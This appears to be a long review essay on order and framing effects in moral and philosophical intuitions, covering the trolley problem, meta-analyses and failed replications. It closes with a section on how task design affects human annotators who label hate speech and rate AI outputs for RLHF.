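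The large 2015 study replicated the order effect on verdicts but not the more striking effect on principles. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. Among other academics the figures were 51% and 58%, a barely significant difference in the opposite direction to the earlier effect, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman cannot explain. Unlike the earlier study, this one left out the moral luck cases, added the disease problems and made half of the participants reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the effect on principles had disappeared.

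One result suggested that principles still depend on context. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is better, worse or the same to harm one person in a face-to-face way when helping several others. Among philosophers who had read Push, 16% said "worse" and 22% said "better", compared with 10% and 32% of those who had read Drop. This fits the idea that people adjust their principles to suit the case they have just judged. However, this was one result among many tests, and other academics showed no clear difference.

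Some moral philosophers, such as followers of W. D. Ross, start from claims about reasons, for example that a death counts against an action whether or not the action is right overall. They would say that order effects on verdicts don't undermine these claims, which might be less sensitive to order. Three experiments tested this with 320, 246 and 300 people living in Britain. Participants said whether saving five lives counted in favour of an action, and whether killing one person counted against it. Those who had first read about someone pushing a bystander off a bridge tended to be less willing to agree that saving five counted in favour of diverting a trolley. The effects were mostly small, and the second experiment found no significant ones.

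The disagreement was more surprising than the order effects. In one experiment, 45% of people denied that killing the bystander counted against diverting the trolley. Many presumably thought the question was whether to divert it. The last experiment used a new wording, which explained that someone can have reasons both for and against the same action. Disagreement seemed to fall slightly, but the order effects were clearest in this experiment.

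### Learning from the first case

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that most experiments of this kind cannot distinguish instability from learning. Researchers usually record each answer before showing the next case, so a person who rates Switch after Push has considered a case that a person who rates Switch first has not yet seen. She may have noticed something the two actions have in common and changed her mind because of it. Horne and Livengood call this updating, and they reserve the term "genuine ordering effects" for differences measured after everyone has seen all the cases.

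They also argue that a general rule against trusting judgements that depend on order would rule out far too much. Order also affects perception, memory and reasoning, and nobody proposes that we stop trusting them. Sometimes order is part of the evidence. For example, a smile followed by a frown suggests a different mood from a frown followed by a smile.

Schwitzgebel accepts that most studies have not ruled out learning, but doubts that it explains his own results. Philosophers have discussed the trolley problem for decades, and he thinks few of them could have learned enough from two short stories to justify a new verdict. He agrees that an order effect alone does not discredit a source of evidence. That depends on how large and how common such effects are, and he puts the shifts in his studies at about 10 to 20 percentage points. The philosophers in the 2012 study also gave their opinion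 of the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading every case, so the effect on that opinion is an ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's definition.

The last of these arguments is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on a guess about what experts can learn, but it rests on the result that did not replicate in 2015. Without that result, Schwitzgebel has to rely on the plausible but untested assumption that experts have nothing left to learn from familiar cases. A researcher could test that assumption by letting participants revise both ratings after reading both cases. If the two groups then agreed, Horne and Livengood would be right about most of the effect. If they still disagreed, learning could not be the whole explanation, since everyone would have the same information.

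Horne and Livengood add that a brief questionnaire is unlikely to have a lasting influence on what a philosopher believes, and so is unlikely to matter to philosophy. Schwitzgebel agrees that a lasting influence is unlikely, but he worries that a philosopher whose verdict depends on what she has just read may lean one way this week and the other next month, and base an argument on whichever verdict she has at the time.

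### Other tests of philosophers

Horvath and Wiegmann tested the expertise defence more broadly in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021). They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five stories, each based on a known bias. In one, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the noise will draw the shark towards him and it will kill a fisherman on the way. Half of the participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the other half, the claim ended by mentioning the fisherman's death instead.

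Across the five stories, framing affected both groups. The effect looked somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not significant. When the stories were analysed separately, framing had a clear effect on philosophers only in a version of the disease problem, and on laypeople in both that story and the shark story. By a more lenient test, three of the five framings affected philosophers and four affected laypeople. The fifth, which tested whether people judge their own actions differently from a stranger's, affected neither group, although Tobia and his colleagues had earlier reported such an effect in philosophers.

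Horvath and Wiegmann think the philosophers had an advantage in the shark story. This is less secure than it sounds, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two effects differing significantly. They acknowledge that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. Even if the advantage is real, they think it gives little support to the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which biases philosophers would resist.

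Extra options can also change people's verdicts. Peter Unger claimed that adding irrelevant options to the Push case would overturn the intuition that pushing is wrong. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports a test of this claim with laypeople and moral philosophers, in which the extra options raised ratings of pushing.

The defence may rest on too high a standard for experts. In *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) distinguish experts who are immune to irrelevant influences from experts who are better informed. A doctor's diagnosis may depend on how tired she is and still be more reliable than her patient's, because she knows which symptoms matter. In their study of 484 people, philosophers were slightly better than non-philosophers at identifying which information in a thought experiment matters to the verdict. This gives some reason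 to prefer philosophers' judgements, but it doesn't help a philosopher whose verdict on Switch depends on whether she has just read Push.

Studies of knowledge cases are similarly mixed. In one comparison, 34% of laypeople but only 4% of epistemologists agreed that a little girl knew the outcome of a coin flip. But the epistemologists also tended to say that people have knowledge in cases like the one about fake barns, where the textbook view is that they don't. If expert intuitions are the standard, the textbook view of this case may be wrong.

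Comparing philosophers with other people can't show what training does, because people with unusual intuitions may be more likely to study philosophy or to stay in it. Another team therefore followed 226 philosophy undergraduates and asked them about ten famous cases every semester for three and a half years, with cognitive science students as a control group. Training seemed to change judgements about individual cases, but not across philosophy as a whole or any one branch of it. The team attributes this to students adopting beliefs about particular cases instead of acquiring a general skill. If so, learning the standard answer to one case would not make a student better prepared for an unfamiliar one.

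All of these studies used questionnaires. In their ordinary work, philosophers rarely judge several cases in quick succession without an argument to connect them, and they can return to a case after a colleague has objected. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the standard method of normative ethics against the experimental results, partly by appealing to what expertise with thought experiments requires. If philosophers correct each other's first reactions, published conclusions could be more stable than individual philosophers' judgements. In a preliminary look at papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which the cases were presented and the conclusions reached.

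More recent work examines what happens before people answer. According to an abstract that Bauer (2026) posted on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen asked people about 15 thought experiments and found that many felt drawn to the answer they rejected. A second study tracked participants' mouse movements and also found signs of conflict. The more popular an answer was, the more it attracted people who rejected it. This is better evidence for conflicting intuitions than Knobe's own experience of the disease problem. It also suggests how order effects could arise, since an earlier case might influence which of two existing intuitions a reader follows. In July 2026 Hannikainen and Knobe were recruiting philosophers for a new survey that compares their intuitions with other people's.

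## Pooled results, failed replications and the dispute over reliability

A single experiment can mislead, as the original Truetemp study apparently did. Researchers therefore repeat experiments with more people and pool the results of many experiments in meta-analyses. The effects of wording on judgements about cases have mostly held up, though some have shrunk, while the effects of people's surroundings have largely disappeared. Philosophers disagree about whether the remaining effects are a reason to distrust moral judgements.

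### Framing in moral judgement

McDonald and colleagues searched three databases for experiments that described the same moral choice in both positive and negative terms. The average outcome had to be the same in both versions, and the judgement had to concern other people, so a decision about a patient's treatment counted only if someone other than the patient was making it. Of the 3,613 articles they found, 109 met these criteria, and those contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants.

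The pooled between-subjects *d* of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.57. For a choice between two about equally popular options, this effect corresponds to a gap of roughly 24 percentage points between the two wordings, about half the gap in the original disease problem. Results varied a lot around this average. Given the variation McDonald and colleagues report, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1.

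They then checked whether the effect depended on who took part or what the scenario was about:

| Comparison | First group (*d*) | Second group (*d*) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students / other people | 0.52 | 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Human lives at risk / not at risk | 0.51 | 0.43 | No |
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 | 0.46 | Yes |
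| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 | 0.53 | No |

The pooled analysis could not test for differences between men and women, because the studies behind 39% of the results did not report how many of each took part.

Most of this evidence comes from the disease problem. The original version supplied 116 of the 243 results, and versions with a different catastrophe or number of lives supplied another 91. Only 36 results came from anything else. If every result counted equally, those 36 would have to average about 0.28 to bring the figure for "all other scenarios" down to 0.46. This rough calculation suggests that framing may influence other moral judgements much less.

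The disease problem also may not ask for a moral judgement, since participants say which programme they favour rather than which is right. McDonald and colleagues excluded experiments that asked only for a choice or preference, but they kept the disease problem, apparently because the choice affects other people's lives.

### Correcting for missing studies

Journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. This publication bias distorts the published results of small experiments most, because a small experiment can reach statistical significance only if the effect it finds is large. If the experiments that fall short of significance go unpublished, the average of the published results will be too high.

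Researchers look for this bias by plotting each result's size against its precision. Large experiments should cluster around the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on either side, forming a funnel. In McDonald and colleagues' plot, one side of the funnel was nearly empty because few small experiments had found small effects. Many results also lay along the threshold for statistical significance. Journals may have rejected results that fell short of it, or researchers may have tried different analyses until their results reached it.

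McDonald and colleagues corrected for the bias with trim and fill. This method sets aside the small experiments that have no counterpart on the other side of the funnel and estimates the centre of the rest. It then restores those experiments and adds a mirror image of each. The correction added 93 imaginary results to the 243 real ones and reduced *d* from 0.50 to 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). For a choice between two equally popular options, 0.22 is a gap of about 11 percentage points.

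The confidence interval makes the corrected figure look more certain than it is. Trim and fill assumes that missing studies explain the lopsided funnel plot. If small experiments found larger effects for some other reason, such as closer supervision of the participants, the correction is too large. If researchers also adjusted their analyses to reach significance, the correction may be too small, since the published results would be inflated.

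For the disease problem, 0.22 is almost certainly too low. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested about 1,400 academics on problems modelled on it and found gaps of 40 points or more. An experiment that large can reach significance without a lucky result. The correction may be more realistic for the less familiar scenarios, but McDonald and colleagues did not report a separate corrected figure for them.

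### The same people under both frames

Only 19 of the 109 articles had within-subjects designs. Their pooled *d* was 0.67 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.89). The within-subjects *d* is a different statistic from the between-subjects one, so this figure is not evidence of a stronger effect.

It also does not show how many people changed their answers. Suppose a question has two options. If 31% of people switch in the expected direction and nobody switches in the other, *d* is 0.67. It is also 0.67 if 48% switch in the expected direction and 7% in the other, a total of 55%. A meta-analysis that pools only *d* therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. The Princeton students who answered the disease problem twice had a *d* of only about 0.27 on the same measure, possibly because many of them recognised the problem the second time.

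### Disgust, clean hands and bitter drinks

Situational factors once seemed to influence moral judgement just as much. Knobe describes early experiments in which people's judgements apparently changed after researchers hypnotised them to feel disgust or exposed them to a foul-smelling spray. Several philosophers took this as evidence that moral intuitions change with a person's surroundings.

In one experiment, all participants watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which someone falls into a toilet. Some could then wash their hands, and their moral judgements differed substantially from the others' (effect size *d* = 0.85). When another team repeated the experiment, *d* was 0.01.

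In another experiment, 57 people drank something sweet, neutral or disgustingly bitter. Those given the bitter drink judged other people's actions much more harshly than those given the sweet one (*d* = 1.22). A replication with 1,137 people found a negligible difference in the opposite direction. The original had only about 19 people per group, so a difference between two groups needed a *d* of roughly 0.66 to be significant, and any significant effect was bound to look large.

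Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 51 studies of this kind, with 5,102 participants. In some, people sat in filthy work areas or listened to the sound of vomiting. The average *d* was 0.11, and it fell to −0.01 after correction for publication bias. Disgust had little or no effect on moral judgement, although Knobe notes that in many cases the researchers had checked that participants did feel disgusted.

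Attempts to make people think more, or less, had similar results. In one study, people who had just solved puzzles designed to encourage reflection were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but a replication with 729 people found no significant effect. In another study, participants had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits while they judged moral dilemmas. The distraction slowed those who chose to sacrifice one person for several, but did not make that choice less common. Another team tried four ways of encouraging reflection, including a forced delay and a financial incentive, and found no effect on judgements about any of four philosophical cases.

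Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instruction to reflect changed some judgements about trolley cases, but it gave people suggestions about what to consider as well as more time to think.

Emotion may still affect moral judgement despite these failures. Knobe (2024), in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don’t Have Much Impact on Judgments*, suggests that emotions may matter only over long periods. His own emotions may have helped to make him a philosopher over many years, but someone else who had them for a day would not take up philosophy. If he is right, the usual five-minute experiment cannot test whether an emotion shapes people's views, and Knobe says he doesn't know what should replace it.

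### Which experiments replicate

To see how reliable experimental philosophy is in general, 20 research teams in eight countries repeated a representative sample of 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the results replicated. Knobe points out that the figure was 90% for studies that changed the text of the case or question. He contrasts these with studies that changed only the surroundings, almost none of which have replicated.

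The project provides limited support for this contrast. About 30 of the 40 studies altered the text, so most of the other ten must have failed to replicate, but some of those compared different kinds of people rather than different surroundings. Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* published the breakdown by type of study, and one reader called the breakdown misleading in several respects. The disgust studies are much better evidence that surroundings matter little.

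The 90% also includes studies that changed the facts of a case, such as Knobe's story about the chairman, as well as those that changed only the wording. A high replication rate therefore shows that people respond predictably to what they read, as they should when the facts change, but not how often they respond to something irrelevant. Knobe also now accepts that one result of this kind was wrong. He and a colleague had reported that people's views on free will depended on whether the example was tax evasion or a more emotionally charged crime like murder.

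Order effects are hard to place in either group. Daily Nous quotes a definition of "context-based" studies as those in which everyone gets the same question but something else about the situation varies. Knobe likewise counts an earlier thought experiment as part of the situation. On this classification, the trolley cases are an exception to his rule, because their order effects have replicated many times.

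He replies that the exception is narrow, and cites Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann, who also think that reading Push makes people notice the victim in Switch. In their view, the death in Push saves the five, but in Switch a separate chain of events kills the one, and someone who reads Switch first can overlook that chain. Wiegmann and Waldmann predicted that Push would not have this effect on a case in which someone shoves three people out of a train's path and thereby causes another person's death, because the rescue and the death again belong to one chain. They found no order effect in that case.

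This is good evidence about why judgements of Switch change so much, but other trolley cases have order effects too. Demaree-Cotton lists a 28-point effect for a trapdoor case, though only 25 people read the cases in each order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger study also found a clear effect for the similar Drop case.

Survey researchers have also replicated order effects, including the one about communist reporters. An earlier question therefore seems to be more like wording than like a smell. Respondents read the question as part of the task, and it can provide a reason or a standard of comparison for answering the next one, which a smell in the room does not.

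### The argument from framing to unreliability

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the framing meta-analysis, thinks that framing effects undermine moral intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that some moral judgements are justified without support from any other belief. In outline, his argument, which Demaree-Cotton quotes in full, is:

1. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, they need support from other beliefs to be justified.
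2. If framing affects our moral intuitions in some circumstances, they are unreliable there.
3. Framing affects our moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs to be justified.

The conclusion allows that many moral judgements are justified, provided that people have reasons for them.

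Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but rejects the second as it stands. Eyesight is not perfectly reliable, yet people are usually justified in believing what they see. In her view, framing makes an intuition unreliable only if it is sufficiently likely that the person would have given an incompatible answer under the other frame. The third premise must then be that this is sufficiently likely in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong had not estimated how likely it is, although he had given a 45% chance of error as an example of a chance that is too high.

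She therefore reviewed the experiments herself. In one, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man named Nick lies about a defect in a car he is selling to Kathy. Participants rated how immoral this was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Lying to the friend was rated as worse than lying to the stranger by 88% of participants when the stranger came first, and by 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order.

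The 30 significant effects averaged about 20%, so she reckons that 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. She thinks this is reliable enough for an intuition to be justified at least initially, though she has no strong view about where the threshold lies.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not give the share of people who would change their answers. They are right, because the difference gives only the minimum share, as in the disease problem. In the car experiment, the true share could be between 22% and 46%, and Demaree-Cotton's 80% is an upper limit on the share of judgements that stay the same.

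However, the objection does not show that she is too optimistic. McDonald and colleagues say their results make moral intuitions look less reliable than she suggests, but their corrected *d* of 0.22 corresponds to a gap of about 11 points, which by her method would leave 89% of judgements unchanged.

The two reviews also share almost no evidence. McDonald and colleagues describe hers as mainly about positive and negative descriptions, but her table covers only order effects and the replacement of a named character with "you". She left out the disease problem because it asks people to choose a programme rather than judge whether a choice is right. She also doubts that replacing "Jim" with "you" is morally irrelevant, because readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

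### How many answers must be wrong

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument depends on how often people are wrong, and the percentages in each group set a minimum for that, no matter who would have changed their answer. If lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger, 12% of people in the car experiment were wrong when the stranger came first and 34% when the friend came first, an average of 23%. If it is not worse, the average is 77%. At least 23% of the answers were therefore wrong.

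If one programme is right and the two descriptions are equivalent, the same calculation gives a minimum error rate of 47% for the disease problem, which is above Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%. In one version of the Switch case, 94% of people called turning the trolley acceptable in one order and 78% did in the other, so the minimum is only 14%. There may therefore be no general answer to whether framing makes moral judgements too unreliable.

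But these minimums come from disagreement, and would be the same if framing had no effect. If 77% of people had agreed on one answer in both orders of the car experiment, at least 23% would still have been wrong. Knobe makes a similar point about a large international study in which 47% of people said free will is possible in a deterministic universe and 53% said it is not. About half of them must be mistaken, however stable their views are.

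Framing effects also give people a reason to doubt their own judgements, and it is harder to dismiss than disagreement. Someone who learns only that others disagree with her can tell herself that she sees the case more clearly. If she learns that people like her often answer according to the description they happen to read, she has less reason to trust her own first reaction.

Laboratory figures could understate the problem in ordinary life, where several influences may act on a judgement at once. Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility but knows of no studies that test it. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of changing an answer, the chance that at least one would change it would be about 49%. She also notes that an average of 20% could mean that everyone is vulnerable some of the time or that a fifth of people are vulnerable all of the time.

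On the other hand, most of the experiments use strange dilemmas that few people have firm opinions about. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing had less influence on strongly held attitudes, and she expects the same of everyday moral judgements. Rewording a question seems unlikely to persuade many people that torturing a child is acceptable. However, survey evidence is mixed on whether firm opinions protect people from wording effects, so her expectation needs testing.

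Even perfect data would not settle how much reliability is enough. McDonald and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the stakes, because a moral mistake can do far more harm in real life than in a questionnaire. Demaree-Cotton allows that important beliefs may have to meet a higher standard, but thinks Sinnott-Armstrong would have to argue for that standard.

### Stable judgements and reliable ones

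Knobe concludes from the failed replications that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable, meaning that people give much the same pattern of answers to the same question whatever the surroundings. He treats framing effects as inconsistency between intuitions that may each be stable. He does not claim that stable intuitions are usually correct, so his view does not counter Sinnott-Armstrong's second premise, which concerns error.

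What a philosopher can do about the problem depends on what influences her judgements. She might never find out if they depended on smells or the weather, but if they depend on how she describes a case, she can describe it another way and check whether her judgement changes. Knobe points out that since Aristotle, philosophers have been working out how to resolve conflicts between intuitions.

Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that a philosopher who checks her intuition in this way is giving it the support from other beliefs that he says it needs. Demaree-Cotton's answer to a similar objection is that evidence against a serious framing threat removes a reason to doubt an intuition, but the belief that turning the trolley is wrong does not follow from anything about framing. The intuition could still be justified without support from other beliefs. This seems correct when a person's verdict stays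 the same after the rewording, but someone whose verdict changes needs a further reason to choose between her two reactions.

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accuse Knobe of cherry-picking his evidence in an earlier paper. The dispute is mainly about demographic differences, and they list 100 studies that found such differences. Knobe replies in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even these studies often show surprisingly similar patterns across groups.

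Some of Stich and Machery's criticisms also apply to research on context and wording. They argue that researchers tend to replicate provocative findings and leave others unchecked. The failed replications that Knobe had cited were of studies from just two papers, both of which openly challenged philosophers' use of intuitions. The disgust studies were famous too, so judging by them may overstate how often context effects fail to replicate. This criticism applies less to the project that repeated 40 studies, because those studies were a representative sample.

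A failed replication can also be mistaken. Stich and Machery give an example from the same project, a study of how people's views about love relate to their views about what names refer to. Its replication had too few participants to detect the effect. A small sample doesn't plausibly explain the failure to replicate the bitter drink result, since that replication had about 20 times as many participants as the original.

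They also interpret the story about Bob and the bank differently. Knobe had taken the lack of a clear stakes effect in many countries as evidence that intuitions are robust. Stich and Machery, who both worked on that study, reply that many philosophers had insisted that the stakes do affect judgements about knowledge, so the result shows how much philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's. Both interpretations fit the data, but neither shows who is right about Bob. If knowledge does depend on the stakes, the readers who gave the same verdict in both versions consistently overlooked something relevant.

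## Experiments on people who rate AI outputs and label training data

When philosophers raise the stakes in a story, they change the case itself, so they can disagree about whether readers' verdicts should change too. Researchers who study AI training data can avoid this dispute by giving people the same items and changing only how they ask for judgements. They have done this more thoroughly with hate speech than with chatbot answers.

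### One labelling task in five versions

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 Americans whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. All annotators read the same definitions and examples and could reread them at any time. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned versions of the task. The versions differed only in layout and order, and all covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet in each version.

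| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Both questions on one screen** | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| **Two screens per tweet, hate speech first** | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| **Two screens per tweet, offensive language first** | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| **All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language** | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| **All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech** | 59.0% | 31.8% |

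Annotators applied each label least often when both questions were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, as Krosnick's theory of satisficing predicts. Others may have exaggerated the difference between the two categories because they saw them side by side. In the last two versions, annotators used each label less often when it came in their second pass through the tweets, perhaps because they were bored. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

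The direction of such effects is also hard to predict. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of the same kind in which the single screen produced the *most* labels for offensive language (40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% for the two-screen versions).

In 2026 Reiter and colleagues recalculated the spread between the five versions. The standard deviation was about 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Both figures were smaller than those they found among language models that labelled the same tweets. Drawing a different random sample of 3,000 tweets would typically change either percentage by less than one point, so a margin of error based only on sampling would be much too narrow.

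The layout explains only part of the spread. Each version had its own group of about 180 annotators, and some groups may have been stricter than others by chance. If annotators' personal rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, chance would produce a spread of about 1.5 points between versions. Removing this chance variation would leave a spread of about 3.0 points for offensive language and 2.2 for hate speech.

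### Models trained on the labels

Kern and colleagues then used each version's labels to train separate classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. They trained the classifiers on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a classifier gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

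On test labels pooled from all five versions, the classifiers for offensive language scored between 77.2% and 80.2%, and those for hate speech between 68.1% and 70.4%. No version was best overall. Labels from the two-screen version that asked about offensive language first produced the best classifiers for offensive language and the worst for hate speech.

Test labels from the single-screen version were harder to predict for offensive language and easier for hate speech, whichever version's labels a classifier had learned from. Classifiers did not do best on test labels from their own version. A developer who tests on only one version could therefore misjudge how good a classifier is.

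The classifiers also disagreed about particular tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between classifiers trained on different versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Agreement between the annotators' own majority labels was lower, at 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. However, two groups of three annotators would often disagree even if they used the same version, so the layout accounts for only part of this disagreement.

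Kern and colleagues offer two ways to interpret the differences. If each tweet has a correct label, some versions produce more errors than others. If the versions are equally valid, a developer who picks one is also choosing what the classifier will count as hate speech, probably without realising it. They recommend collecting labels with several versions.

### Changing the preference question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the wording of the question they asked participants. The participants first learned the rules of a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing points for moving and gaining points for collecting coins or reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

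One path can be better than another because it has earned more points so far or because it shows better decisions, such as heading straight for the goal instead of picking up a nearby coin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the difference to a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a mistake. A developer who fits a reward model has to assume that people judge in one of these ways. In the usual formula for RLHF, *r*_A and *r*_B would stand for either the points each path earned or how close each came to the best possible play.

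Three groups of nine people compared the same pairs of paths. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices slightly towards the path with more points. The question about decisions also moved choices in the intended direction, but not significantly. Reward models trained on answers to either of these two questions led to near-optimal play more often than models trained on answers to the neutral question.

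This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The significance test compared individual choices, and choices by the same person are not independent, so the result depends heavily on which nine people were in each group.

A second experiment added tunnels that move the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision can turn out badly. One group of ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The question did not have the intended effect. It significantly changed only how well the answers fitted a different standard, the quality of the decisions.

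Other interventions worked better than rewording. People's choices shifted clearly when the screen showed each path's points or how far it fell short of the best play, and when the researchers taught them to calculate one of these figures.

These shifts aren't necessarily errors. Someone can sensibly say that one path had the better outcome and the other showed better judgement. With the neutral question, each person has to decide what "prefer" means, and the developer won't know which meaning they chose.

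### The missing experiment on chatbots

These results do not apply directly to chatbots. Developers usually ask people to compare single replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the two senses of "better" largely disappears when there is only one step to judge. No large published experiment seems to have randomly varied the wording of the question for people who rate chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in existing preference datasets, but we can't tell from such data how people would have answered a different question.

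Developers therefore have little evidence to guide their choice of wording. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ strikingly in how they design the task, including its instructions, and often give partial reasons for their choices or none. Raters' answers can also depend on what they think the task is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they thought their answers would train an AI system.

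The labelling experiments only partly substitute for the missing experiment, because they are a poor guide to how large the effects on chatbot ratings would be. They do show that layout can change people's labels even when everyone has the same definitions, and that these changes can affect the model trained on them. But an annotator labelling a tweet has to decide how bad it must be to count as hate speech, so a layout that makes everyone slightly more reluctant to tick a box will lower the percentage of tweets labelled as hate speech. When annotators compare two chatbot answers, the same reluctance would apply to both and mostly cancel out.

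A change in what raters look for would not cancel out. They might prefer the longer answer if the question made them think of thoroughness, and the shorter one if it made them think of brevity. Kern and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about this because the definitions never changed. The effect of wording on chatbot ratings could therefore be smaller or much larger than 3 points, just as the gaps in the General Social Survey ranged from less than one point to 44.

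To test this with an 80% chance of detecting a 3.3-point shift in an evenly split choice, researchers would need about 3,600 independent choices for each wording. They would need more if each person made several choices.

### Supplying what the user left out

Raters may also disagree because they are imagining different users. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for a healthy adult than for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from datasets used to test language models. About 76% were open-ended, 19% asked for an opinion and 18% lacked essential information, with some queries in more than one category.

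Malaviya and colleagues had language models invent context for such queries by writing up to ten follow-up questions, with answers about the user. They compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters had the context. In the second, only the raters had it. In the third, the models also had it and wrote new answers. Three people judged each pair of answers, for 100 queries per pair of models in each setting. The table shows how often the majority preferred each model, leaving out ties.

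| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% | 53% / 33% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B** | 59% / 38% | 46% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| **Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large** | 39% / 54% | 37% / 50% | 49% / 34% |

The paper's main finding is that context can change which model wins. With human raters, this happened only when the models also had the context, so the raters were judging different answers. When only the raters had the context, the winner never changed. Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9, but each figure comes from fewer than 90 queries on which the raters reached a clear majority, so the change could well be due to chance.

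Giving raters context may still have improved their judgements. The average share of raters who sided with the majority rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points in each pair, although none of these increases was statistically significant. Raters also cited style, tone or length less often as reasons for their choices.

The context may not explain the whole effect, because the raters who had it also checked whether each answer met each of the user's requirements before choosing. This checklist could have changed what they paid attention to. A fourth group with the context but no checklist would have separated the two effects.

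If a rater changes her mind after learning that the user has high blood pressure, she is responding sensibly to relevant information. Her first judgement wasn't necessarily a mistake, because she had to guess who was asking.

### Scores and rankings

Slovic's gamblers often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for a similar conflict in ratings of AI outputs. People scored individual answers from Alpaca, an early chatbot, from 1 to 7. Separately, people saw the same answers in pairs and chose the better one or called the two equal. The table shows the percentage of 500 pairs with each combination of scoring and comparison results.

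| | Ranked equal | Ranked A higher | Ranked B higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal scores** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **A scored higher** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| **B scored higher** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two methods gave the same result for about 41% of pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and in the remaining 14% they picked opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues describe both kinds of disagreement as contradictory, though a seven-point scale makes ties likely, because a rater who slightly prefers one answer may still give both a 5.

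An agreement rate of 41% is still poor, because unrelated scores and rankings would have matched about 33% of the time.

Much of this disagreement may arise because people disagree even when they use the same method. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever only one side called the answers equal. By the same rule, the scores and rankings in the table agree 63% of the time. The two calculations may combine raters' judgements differently, but the results suggest that people who used different methods agreed about as often as people who used the same one. Alpaca's answers to a given query may have been too similar for anyone to rank reliably.

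The choice of method also affected comparisons between models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on rankings from GPT-3.5. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, then asked people to judge the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people ranked the answers, training on rankings improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and training on scores by 5.3. When people scored the answers, training on rankings improved it by 4.3 points and training on scores by 5.0. That 0.7-point difference is too small to show that training on scores was better, but a developer who evaluated the answers only with scores would have missed the apparent advantage of training on rankings.

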